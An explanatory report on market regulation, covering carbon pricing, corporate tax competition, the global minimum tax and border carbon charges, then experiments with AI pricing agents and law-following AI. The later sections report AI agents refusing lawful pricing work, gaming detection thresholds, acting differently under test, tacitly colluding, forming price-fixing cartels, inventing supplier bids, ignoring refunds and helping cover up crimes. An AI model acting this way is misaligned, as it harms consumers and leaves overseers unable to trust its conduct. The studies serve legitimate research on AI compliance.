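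Colmer and colleagues use a model to explain how emissions fell while output held steady. In the model, new equipment costs a lot to install but is cheaper to run. The fuel savings justify the purchase only when there is a carbon price, but once the equipment is installed, the firm's running costs are lower than before. If this is right, the rule changed which investment was most profitable and left the details to the firm.

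The study has limits that a reader should weigh. Even after the pairing, the regulated firms typically emitted about two and a half times as much as their partners. When Colmer and colleagues insisted on much closer matches, the sample shrank by almost half and the effects were no longer statistically significant, though the estimate for the early years stayed similar. The sample contains only firms that appear in the records throughout, so it would miss any that the carbon price ruined. (Regulated firms were no more likely than others to drop out.)

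Studies of other countries give mixed results for emissions. Emissions fell in Norway but not in Germany, only emissions per unit of output fell in Lithuania, and results for Britain conflict. The studies more consistently find that the market did not harm firms' economic performance. This is encouraging for competitiveness, but permits cost only €8 to €15 for most of the later period, and manufacturers usually received theirs free. Firms that receive valuable free permits for staying in Europe have little reason to leave, so the French data are a weak test of whether a strict carbon price would drive industry abroad.

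### A cap above the emissions

In the carbon market's first years, governments set the limit too high. The price of a permit rose above €30, then halved in April 2006, when the first data on actual emissions showed that firms held more permits than they needed. Firms could not use these permits after 2007, and by the end of that year the permits were worth almost nothing. In the earlier example, where firms A and B emitted 200 tonnes between them, this would be like setting a cap of 210 tonnes.

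The mistake arose because most countries did not collect data on carbon emissions before the market existed, so governments had to rely heavily on forecasts, many of them from the firms themselves. The rule's strictness depended on these forecasts, and since permits were free, every firm gained by forecasting high.

This seems at odds with the 14% cut that Colmer and colleagues found in the same years. One explanation is that contracts for permits in the next period, from 2008, kept trading at €15 to €20 while the price of current permits collapsed. A boiler lasts for decades, so a firm buying one in 2006 had reason to consider the later price. That would fit Przeworski and Wallerstein's point about expected taxes. But a large effect from a cap that did not bind is also a reason for slightly less confidence in the study's pairing of firms.

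Volkswagen got around a strict limit on nitrogen oxides by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the conditions of an official laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from cars driven on ordinary roads, and two Volkswagen models emitted between 5 and 35 times the American limit. The company later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The official test measured the right pollutant, but at a time the firm could predict. By contrast, just over half of the nitrogen oxide emissions that American manufacturers reported in 2008 were measured directly, by continuous monitors or other means, according to Shapiro and Walker, which leaves less room for faking.

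### Taxes when investment falls

If Lindblom was right that markets punish governments automatically, then where businesses invest less, governments should soon tax them less. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, found this pattern in 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Low business investment was associated with reductions in corporate tax, especially in economic crises, when governments also cut personal income taxes.

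But the reductions were fairly small, and they varied with each country's politics. Swank concluded that governments have choices, and suggested that some may have cut corporate taxes as part of a wider policy that kept investment going and also met their supporters' demands. This evidence does not fit a strict version of structural dependence, in which any government would do the same.

A defender of Lindblom could reply that the study misses reforms that governments drop because they fear investors will react. In those cases investment never falls and no tax cut follows, so a statistician would have found nothing to record in Lindblom's town with the chemical plant. Swank's estimates measure only how governments reacted to low investment that actually happened, and most of the constraint may lie in the ideas they gave up beforehand.

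The period matters too, because for much of it capital controls made it hard for owners in many of these countries to invest abroad instead.

### Competition over corporate tax rates

Corporate tax rates fell as governments lifted these controls. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) tests whether one change caused the other, using data on 21 countries from 1982 to 1999. It distinguishes two tax rates that affect different decisions.

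A firm deciding whether to build a factory cares about the tax on the next euro invested. That tax can be zero even if the official rate is 25%, provided the firm can deduct the whole cost of the factory at once, as in Przeworski and Wallerstein's tax on profit taken out of the firm. But when a multinational decides where to report a profit it already has, only the official rate matters. Suppose it earns €1 million a year from a patent and pays 25% tax on it. If a subsidiary in a country with a 12.5% rate owns the patent and charges the rest of the group for using it, the company saves €125,000 a year without moving any workers.

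Devereux and colleagues estimated how each country's tax rates responded to changes in other countries' rates, and found that countries competed over both kinds of rate. Only countries without capital controls competed in this way. This is the strongest part of the study, because if governments had cut taxes together only because they were persuaded by the same ideas, such as those behind the American tax reform of 1986, countries with capital controls should have cut theirs too. By their estimate, the relaxation of capital controls explains almost the entire fall in official rates over the period.

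Later work mostly supports the existence of tax competition but leaves its strength uncertain. *What do we know about corporate tax competition?* (Devereux and Loretz, 2012) reviewed the research and found evidence for it mostly within the European Union, with small countries appearing to lead. This makes sense, since a small country that cuts its tax rate gives up little revenue from its own firms and can gain a lot from foreign ones. Heimberger's *Corporate tax competition* combined 604 estimates from 33 studies and also found that countries compete, with no consistent sign of publication bias. The size of the effect varied with technical choices, particularly how much weight a study gave to each of a country's possible rivals.

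Corporate tax cuts may also raise growth less than governments expect. Gechert and Heimberger (2021), in *Do corporate tax cuts boost economic growth?*, gathered 441 estimates from 42 studies and found that researchers had tended to publish results favourable to tax cuts. After correcting for this, they could not rule out that corporate taxes have no effect on growth. A country can still gain by undercutting its neighbours, because attracting reported profits brings in revenue even if companies build no factories there. But the finding suggests that much of this tax competition redistributes revenue among countries and adds little to what they produce.

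Corporate tax rates sometimes rise as well. The overview *Tax Competition* cites the British government that took office in 2010, which announced that it wanted the most competitive corporate tax in the G20 and cut the rate from 28% to 20%. In 2023 a later government, led by the same party, raised it to 25% for companies with larger profits. Even during the decades when rates were falling, corporate tax revenue held up as a share of national income in most rich countries, partly because governments removed reliefs and partly because profits grew. Competition narrowed the range of rates governments could set, but they still had considerable choice within it.

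### Strict rules that spread abroad

According to the race-to-the-bottom thesis, governments will compete over regulation as they do over tax. The pollution studies give this little support, since neither American nor French firms seem to have moved much polluting production abroad. In some cases strict rules have spread to other countries instead.

The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Other American states adopted the limits, and carmakers that had already redesigned their cars for California had less reason to resist them elsewhere. A company can also gain from a rule that raises its rivals' costs more than its own. In the 1980s German carmakers, which sold many cars in the United States, were more willing than their French and Italian rivals to accept strict limits in Europe.

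The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar Brussels effect, in which a large market sets a strict standard and some firms that want to sell there find it cheaper to meet the standard everywhere than to make two versions of the product. Bradford argued that this happens only if the market is large, its regulators are competent and willing to be strict, and firms find it impractical to split their production. The rule must also apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers.

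Apple's response to two European laws illustrates the last condition. The EU required phones to use a common charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the port on its new iPhones worldwide in 2023, because making two versions would have cost more. Another EU law obliged Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone. Apple at first allowed them only for users in the EU, since software can work differently depending on where the customer lives. In 2018, shortly before Europe's data protection law took effect, Facebook similarly moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to its American one. Many governments later chose to copy parts of the European law.

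These examples come from case studies, which tend to cover places where the effect occurred, so they cannot show how often strict rules spread. They do help to sort rules into types. Rules about physical products sold in rich markets tend to spread, while rules about how factories treat workers usually do not, because a firm can pay the French minimum wage in France without paying it in Vietnam. Firms can easily offer different versions of software in different countries, which affects how far any one country's AI rules will reach.

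Access to a government's market gives it the least leverage over taxes on profit, because these taxes set no product standard for customers to insist on and firms can sometimes move profit through paperwork alone. Governments that want to tax mobile firms therefore need another source of leverage.

### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax is the most ambitious attempt so far. More than 130 governments agreed on it in 2021 through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It applies to corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% in every country where they earn a profit.

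National governments collect the tax, and the agreement sets the order in which they may claim whatever is missing. The country where the group earned the profit goes first and may charge a domestic top-up. If it does not, the country of the group's headquarters may collect the difference. If that country does not either, other countries where the group operates may do so. The table uses the example of a group that earns €100 million in a country with a 5% tax rate. It leaves out an allowance that exempts some profit in proportion to the group's payroll and equipment in the country.

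| Situation | Low-tax country collects | Other countries collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | €5 million | nothing | €5 million |
| Minimum tax, no domestic top-up | €5 million | €10 million | €15 million |
| Minimum tax, with domestic top-up | €15 million | nothing | €15 million |

Once the minimum applies, the 5% rate no longer attracts the group, which pays €15 million either way. If the low-tax country declines to collect the top-up, €10 million goes to foreign treasuries instead. In the tax competition model, a country that left the agreement gained because capital flowed in, but here no capital does, so even a government that cares nothing for international cooperation does better by charging 15%.

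Low-tax countries have behaved accordingly. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the tax, despite earlier fears that companies would leave (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). In Ireland, whose ordinary rate is 12.5%, the new rate brought in about an extra €1 billion in July (The Irish Times, *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July*, 2026). Ireland collected a record €10.8 billion in corporate tax in November, although good earnings in the technology industry also contributed (The Irish Times, *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through*, 2026). The finance minister, Simon Harris, expects the higher rate to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). These are early figures from a country that hosts unusually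 profitable multinationals, but they are consistent with the theory.

The United States never adopted the rules, and in 2025 it threatened extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. The G7, a group of large rich economies, settled the dispute in June 2025 by agreeing to exempt American corporate groups from part of the system, and the United States dropped the threat. The 147 countries in the OECD's tax forum accepted the terms on 5 January 2026, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026).

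Under these terms, neither the headquarters country nor any other country may collect the missing tax from a group whose ultimate parent is American. The exemption covers financial years that begin in 2026 or later. The official reason, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Any country with a suitable tax system can in principle qualify, but the accounting network RSM noted that only the United States did when the package came out.

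RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* explains that American groups still owe the domestic top-up tax in countries that charge one. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, other governments obtained a renewed commitment that domestic top-up taxes come first in return for the exemption. An American group in Ireland therefore pays the same 15% as other groups there.

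The problem arises in a country without a top-up, where the American group in the table would pay €5 million plus whatever its own government charged. The American tax on foreign profits is calculated on a group's total foreign income, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes on an island. A low rate can therefore attract American companies again. Ireland could even be tempted to repeal its top-up, because its many American companies would save money and might report more profit there. It has shown no sign of this so far, and the revenue is a strong reason to keep the top-up. But for American multinationals, the world's largest group, the minimum now depends on each host country's willingness to keep charging it.

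Governments agreed on a minimum rate, and countries that had relied on low rates now profit from enforcing it. But the country with the most powerful companies obtained an exemption by threatening the others, and the companies it protects include most of the leading AI developers.

Speck asks whether the minimum tax will start another round of competition between governments, this time through regulation and tax incentives. The January package allows some incentives tied to real activity in a country, such as jobs and equipment. This kind of competition at least requires real investment, such as a factory or laboratory, while competition for patents held by letterbox companies did not.

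### A carbon charge at the border

The EU's carbon border charge applies the same idea to pollution. Since January 2026, importers of certain goods, including steel, cement and aluminium, have had to account for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them abroad. From 2027, importers will buy certificates to cover these emissions, starting with those for goods imported in 2026. Their price follows the price of permits in the EU carbon market.

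Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and that a permit costs €70. A steelmaker in Spain that receives no free permits pays €140. If it moves to a country without a carbon price and ships the steel back, the importer pays the same €140. If the new country charges €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the producer pays €60 there, and the importer can deduct this and pay the remaining €80. Moving therefore no longer reduces the carbon cost of steel sold in Europe.

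The deduction gives foreign governments the same incentive that the domestic top-up gives Ireland. A country that exports steel to Europe can collect the money itself or leave it to the EU. Several exporting countries have since worked on their own carbon prices, and in 2025 China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium. The European charge was probably one of several reasons, since China had planned the expansion for years.

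The charge closes less of the gap than the example implies. European steelmakers that export outside the EU still pay for carbon, while their rivals may not. A foreign firm can send steel from its cleanest mill to Europe and sell the output of its dirtier ones elsewhere, without changing its total emissions. The original list consists mainly of basic materials, so a foreign manufacturer could build a machine from high-carbon steel and sell it in Europe without paying the charge. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding many products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium. Each addition requires officials to estimate emissions along a longer chain of foreign suppliers.

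Importers also pay very little so far. The EU is gradually withdrawing free permits from its own producers between 2026 and 2034, and it is raising the border charge at the same pace to treat importers and EU producers alike. In 2026 the EU cut free permits by only 2.5%. Nobody can yet measure whether the charge keeps industry in Europe, and the French evidence from 2005 to 2012 is no substitute, because those firms had free permits and faced a low permit price.

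### Managers and officials in the data

All of these estimates describe firms in which people made the decisions. According to Colmer and colleagues, the French manufacturers cut emissions cheaply because the carbon price made it worthwhile to buy equipment that also saved fuel. Perhaps some of those savings had been available for years, and busy managers had overlooked them until the carbon price drew their attention to energy. An AI-run firm might have found them already. It would then respond to a new carbon price quickly and precisely, but it would have fewer cheap cuts left to make, so the same price would reduce its output more than the French estimates suggest.

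The finding that few firms moved dirty production abroad may not apply to AI-run firms either. The data come from decades when moving meant finding and training new workers, an obstacle that Trammell and Patel expect automation to remove. If they are right, the cost of moving would fall while the cost of obeying the rule stayed the same, and estimates from human-run factories would understate how many firms leave. The minimum tax and the border charge would be less affected, because they remove the gain from moving and do not rely on moving being expensive.

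The governments in these studies had human staff and taxed human wages. The 16 democracies in Swank's study drew much of their revenue from workers, which may be one reason they could respond so mildly when businesses invested less. A government that relied mainly on a few AI companies for revenue would probably respond more strongly, but no country in the sample did.

Officials also had to find out what firms were doing. An inspector applying the minimum tax has to check how a group calculated its profit in every country where it operates, and the border charge requires someone to verify the emissions of a steel mill on another continent. Companies with AI systems can produce such calculations in very large numbers, though tax offices can use AI too and may gain as much from it. The existing studies cover human accountants and human inspectors, and they don't estimate what happens when one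 side automates before the other.

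## Experiments with AI agents under market rules

Few companies yet let AI systems make most of their decisions, so researchers who want to know how AI-run firms respond to rules simulate small markets. A program simulates the buyers and calculates each seller's sales from the prices on offer. AI agents act as the sellers. The researcher tells each agent to earn as much profit as it can, and may add a rule, such as a ban or a fine. Researchers can run the same market hundreds of times and change one thing, which they can't do with real factories. But the buyers, the products and usually the regulator are only formulas, and an experiment may leave out whatever matters most in a real market.

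### High prices without an agreement

Most of these experiments concern prices. Competition law mainly forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, so it may not cover tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting theirs too. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple trial-and-error programs could learn to do this, though only after long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would do it without special training.

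In their market, two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make. In each of 300 rounds both agents set a price, then see both prices and their own sales and profit. They cannot exchange messages, and their instructions don't mention cooperation or price wars. The demand formula gives these profits for one round:

| Prices | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
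| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| A charges $1.92, B cuts to $1.66 | $20 | $41 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because neither seller can then earn more by changing only its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92. If both sellers charge $1.92, B can gain $7 in one round by undercutting A. But if A responds by going back to $1.47, B earns $12 less in every later round than it did before the cut. A seller that expects this response has reason to keep its price at $1.92.

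Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4, and measured the results over the last 50 rounds. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. The first version mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and the average price was $1.69. The second only repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers reset some runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, prices rose. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with the more advanced GPT-5.2 and the second version of the instructions. The average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive level.

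AI agents may charge high prices because they are enforcing a cartel or because they have misjudged the market. The difference matters to regulators because better software might correct a mistake but strengthen a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next moves with those in the original. A rival maximizing only its current profit would lower its own price by 29 to 44 cents for each dollar of the cut. Of nine pricing agents that used language models without extra training, only GPT-5.2 clearly exceeded this response. It matched cuts in full, though only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Some of the others had settled on prices that depended on the currency unit, which a seller who understood the market would ignore.

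Tran and Yu also trained a very small model by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earned it more. When the model trained against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one. When it trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices at the monopoly level. When it trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match price cuts. In four of nine training runs, pairs of agents trained against the undercutting rival then kept prices high in a way that made large cuts unprofitable. A company could therefore end up with an agent that enforces high prices even though no one asked for one.

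### What weakens collusion

Fish and colleagues used two sellers, which were identical agents in most runs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this setup in a similar market. They ran each arrangement ten times, with sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical agents that plan ahead | 22% |
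| One plans ahead, one considers only current profit | 10% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three identical agents | 36% |
| Four identical agents | 11% |
| Five identical agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |

These results support ordinary competition policy, which tries to keep the number of sellers up and to limit the sharing of price data. But the effects were weaker when Keppo and colleagues ran five repetitions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two identical agents priced 57% above the competitive level. The markup was still 36% when one of them considered only current profit and 42% when one could not see its rival's past prices. These differences cut the markup by a quarter to two-fifths, compared with more than half for the DeepSeek agents. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a regulator should not assume that differences among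 firms will keep disrupting collusion as the models change.

What an agent sees and how often it decides also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. Most conventional learning programs ended up near that level. Language-model agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices well above cost. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only periodically chose a mix of prices to draw from at random, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority cannot judge a pricing agent by its model and instructions alone.

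### A ban in the instructions and a ban with fines

The simplest way to impose a rule on an AI agent is to write it into the agent's instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared this with two other measures. The experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market that Fish and colleagues designed, with the same two versions of the instructions.

| Measure | Average price, instructions stress profitability | Average price, instructions mention undercutting | Competitive price |
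|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| A warning that someone monitors the market | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| A penalty that grows with overcharging | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| A third seller with random prices | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

The warning removed more than half of the overcharge in the version that stressed profitability, and the penalty removed most of it. Nobody told the agents about the penalty. They saw only that high prices earned less than expected, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had inferred a regulator. Alchian expected taxes and wages to shape an industry in the same way, whatever its managers understood. Garra calls the results exploratory because each figure comes from seven runs of one model. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but to do the same, a government would have to bring a real competitor into the market.

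In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. They used a market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) in which two firms decide how much of two goods to make and tend to divide the market, so that each good has one dominant seller. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings and ran 90 markets under each of three regimes. The first had no rule. The second added a written prohibition on collusion and market division to each agent's instructions. In the third, a program watched for signs of market division and responded with warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and sometimes a suspension. Firms could earn back good standing.

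Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rule, 44% with the written prohibition and 5.6% with enforcement. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The prohibition made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with it than without it. Agents still misbehaved often enough under enforcement that the program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 markets received at least one warning or penalty. The rule therefore worked mainly by making collusion expensive, just as fines under a cap-and-trade law are meant to make hiding emissions expensive.

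However, the program detected market division partly by measuring how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the sales of each good were, and the researchers scored the results with the same two statistics. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish firms that competed from firms that learned to keep those statistics low. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines may explain part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

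Written prohibitions sometimes work. When Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices went from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. The model overreacted here but ignored a prohibition in another market, perhaps because an agent that sets prices can comply by charging less, while an agent that divides its output between two goods has no equally obvious way to comply. Even where a written ban works, firms have little reason to include it in their agents' instructions, and an authority may not be able to check whether they have.

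### Whether agents obey the law under pressure

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models against theories of why people obey the law. People may comply because they expect a penalty, because they accept the lawmaker's authority, or because they take a law as a sign of what others consider right. Each theory explained part of the agents' behaviour. Some models treated a regulation as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording did not sound like a command. Money, a manager's demands, news that competitors were breaking the rule and pressure from employees all led to many violations. Under identical conditions, compliance rates differed by 46 percentage points between models, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions predicted which models would comply. The same regulation could therefore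 affect one company much more than another, depending on which model each had bought.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a harsher test. Researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits, then instructed them to help cover up fraud and violent crime. Twelve complied in at least half of the trials, including seven that complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and two of Anthropic's Claude models resisted. The test used one invented scenario, which the researchers had developed on a model that went along with it, so the figures do not estimate how often agents would commit crimes in ordinary work. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) is better suited to estimating that, because it gives agents innocent requests in six areas of European law, including competition and consumer protection, and checks whether the actions they choose are legal.

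In longer simulations, agents have broken rules without being urged to. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. In some versions the models compete and can write to each other, so they can make agreements that competition law forbids. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished that test with the most money. It also made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

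If dishonest agents regularly earned more, competition would favour them, just as Briefs expected it to favour firms with low standards. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* seems to support the idea that dishonest agents earn more, since Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But Andon Labs also found that the model, at its highest setting, had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which could explain the lower earnings instead.

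None of these experiments directly tests whether AI systems find interpretations of a tax code or regulation that defeat its purpose. The pricing studies come closest. GPT-5.2 refused to help with fraud and violence, but in other experiments it kept prices high and matched price cuts without any agreement, which competition law may not forbid. An agent could therefore pass a test of whether it obeys the law and still charge the high prices that the law is meant to prevent.

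### Taxes set by a learning system

In some simulations a learning system sets the rule as well. In The AI Economist (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues simulated a small society whose members gathered materials, built houses and traded. A learning "planner" set income tax rates, observed how the members responded and adjusted the rates to raise a score the researchers had chosen, which was productivity multiplied by equality.

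In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) simulated two American markets, one with two health insurers and one with five lenders, serving customers with high, middle and low incomes. Firms charged each group whatever earned the most, and many poorer customers went without insurance or loans. A regulator taxed each firm's profit according to how unequally it served the three groups. For example, a lender that served 30% of its richest potential customers and 17% of its poorest would have a fairness score of 0.87, which is 1 minus the 13-point gap. Under a simple starting schedule with 20 tax bands, it would pay 10% of its profit. The regulator then changed the rate in each band over many rounds of training while the firms recalculated their prices. A penalty for moving far from the starting schedule kept the final one easy to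 understand.

| Market and rule | Profit after tax (cartel = 1) | Equal access (maximum 1) | Customers who buy nothing | Score the regulator maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, no tax | 0.70 | 0.82 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Insurance, learned tax | 0.71 | 0.90 | 12% | 0.63 |
| Insurance, cartel | 1.00 | 0.85 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Credit, no tax | 0.63 | 0.66 | 17% | 0.42 |
| Credit, learned tax | 0.62 | 0.77 | 22% | 0.48 |
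| Credit, cartel | 1.00 | 0.71 | 40% | 0.71 |

The learned tax made access more equal in both markets while barely reducing profits, as supporters of setting collective goals through market rules would hope. But more people went without a loan in the credit market, because the measure depends on how equally a market treats groups, not on how many people it serves. Low-income customers gained in both markets, while middle- and high-income customers dropped out more often.

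The cartel results show a larger problem with the goal. Thibodeau and colleagues included a cartel only to find the highest possible profit, but it beats the learned tax on the regulator's own score. The score multiplies firms' average profit after tax by equality of access, so it gives no direct weight to low prices or to the number of people served, and it counts tax revenue as a loss. A regulator that could push firms into a cartel would have raised its score by doing so, while leaving a third or more of customers unserved. The researchers recognise that equal access is not a sufficient measure of fairness and suggest alternatives. A learning system can find a better tax for a given goal, but here a few researchers chose the goal, whereas a legislature would normally debate the choice between equal access and wider access.

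The simulated firms were also unusually easy to govern. They calculated their best prices and accepted the tax. They could not misreport whom they served, move abroad or lobby for a different score.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers build advanced AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. It bases this on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee who breaks the law on an employer's orders remains accountable, which stops employers from profiting by having others do harm for them. A company that replaced its employees with software that had no duty to obey the law would escape this check. The proposal would restore part of what AI-run firms lose when no employee is there to refuse.

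Law-following agents would also make other rules easier to enforce, since an authority cannot inspect every transaction. But a cautious agent may refuse lawful work. When Fish and colleagues tested models on setting a monopolist's prices, an older Claude model stopped two of its three runs because it would not complete the task. Developers also cannot rely on a model's description of its own behavior. When asked whether it would help form a cartel, GPT-4 answered no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in the experiment.

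Legal uncertainty is harder to handle. Lawyers often disagree about whether an act is legal until a court rules, and the answer may differ between countries. Developers would have to decide how sure an agent must be that an act is illegal before it refuses. An agent that refuses only when the law is clear will exploit every grey area for its user, while one that refuses whenever there is doubt in effect lets its developer extend the law without a vote. Tacit collusion is one of these grey areas, so a law-following pricing agent might still keep prices high until legislators changed the law.

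Competition is another obstacle. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents without credible means of making them safe, and notes that society has not done so. A developer that builds in refusal on its own could lose customers to one that does not. Homann's remedy for this problem would be a law requiring all agents to follow the law, along with officials able to test them. Such agents would also serve whoever writes the laws, including a government that abuses its power.

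### From simulated markets to real ones

Most real markets have more than two sellers, changing products and unknown demand. Collusion is harder in these conditions, as the five-seller runs suggest. *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (Maymin, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation, that detecting a seller that cheats on the others becomes very hard to compute in complex markets. However, most pricing experiments may understate collusion because they forbid agents to communicate, and the Vending-Bench agents used email to fix prices when they had it. Models may also behave differently if they infer that they are being tested.

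Some evidence comes from real firms. A study of German petrol stations, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors used them. That fits Keppo and colleagues' own result that mismatched sellers collude less. Fish and colleagues cite research which found that firms adopting AI pricing then increased their markups faster, though firms that were gaining market power may have been the most interested in it. Little of this evidence concerns language-model agents, which airlines and online marketplaces have only recently begun to use for pricing.

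The effect sizes are poor forecasts because the markup in these experiments ranged from well below zero to 57%, depending on the model, the instructions and the number of sellers. The comparisons between kinds of rule are more reliable, since two teams using different models and different kinds of market both found that penalties reduced collusion more than words did. But the regulators in their experiments saw every price or quantity in real time and could calculate the competitive outcome exactly. A real authority would have to estimate that outcome, largely from data that the firms hold.

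## The making of AI regulation since 2025

Researchers wrote the rules in the simulated markets, and the sellers had no say in them. Real AI companies employ lobbyists, fund candidates and comment on the bills that would bind them. Since 2025, legislators in Washington, the American states and Brussels have tried to set limits for an industry whose leaders say none of them can risk slowing down alone. Their results so far offer some evidence of whether the public can still choose the rules for its most competitive firms.

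### What an industry wants from its regulator

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The idea goes back to a 1971 article in which the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. He rejected the belief that governments regulate mainly to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article.

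Stigler's mechanism came from the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why small groups organise more easily than large ones (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a rule would cost three companies $100 million each and would be worth $3 to each of 100 million citizens. The total cost and the total benefit are both $300 million, but hardly any citizen would give up an evening for $3, while each company would spend several million dollars to stop the rule.

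Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers used many trucks, and where railways hauled freight over long distances, so that trucks threatened them less. AEI's *A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024) notes that Stigler also thought governments sometimes force regulation on an industry that does not want it, a qualification people often forget.

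An AI company could gain from politics by keeping legislators from passing any rules, by getting one weak national law to replace several strict local ones, or by supporting rules so expensive to follow that small rivals give up. Stigler's best-known examples, such as licences that keep newcomers out of a trade, are of the last kind. Critics often suspect the leading AI companies of wanting rules that shut out rivals, but most of the industry's political money since 2025 has gone towards light regulation and a single national law.

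### What lobbying buys

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) is probably the best measurement of lobbying's effect on legislation. Kang collected all federal energy legislation from the 2007–2008 Congress, along with the energy industry's lobbying, and modelled lobbying as a contest in which each side chooses how much to spend. According to her slides, *Lobbying for Power*, the spending changed a bill's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing interests cancelled each other out. Yet the major energy firms earned an average return of more than 130% on their spending.

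Both results can be true because so much money depends on a law. If a firm stands to gain $2 billion from a bill and raises its chances by 0.05 percentage points, it gains $1 million on average. If the lobbying cost $430,000, the return is a little over 130%. A company can therefore profit from lobbying for years without changing the outcome of any bill.

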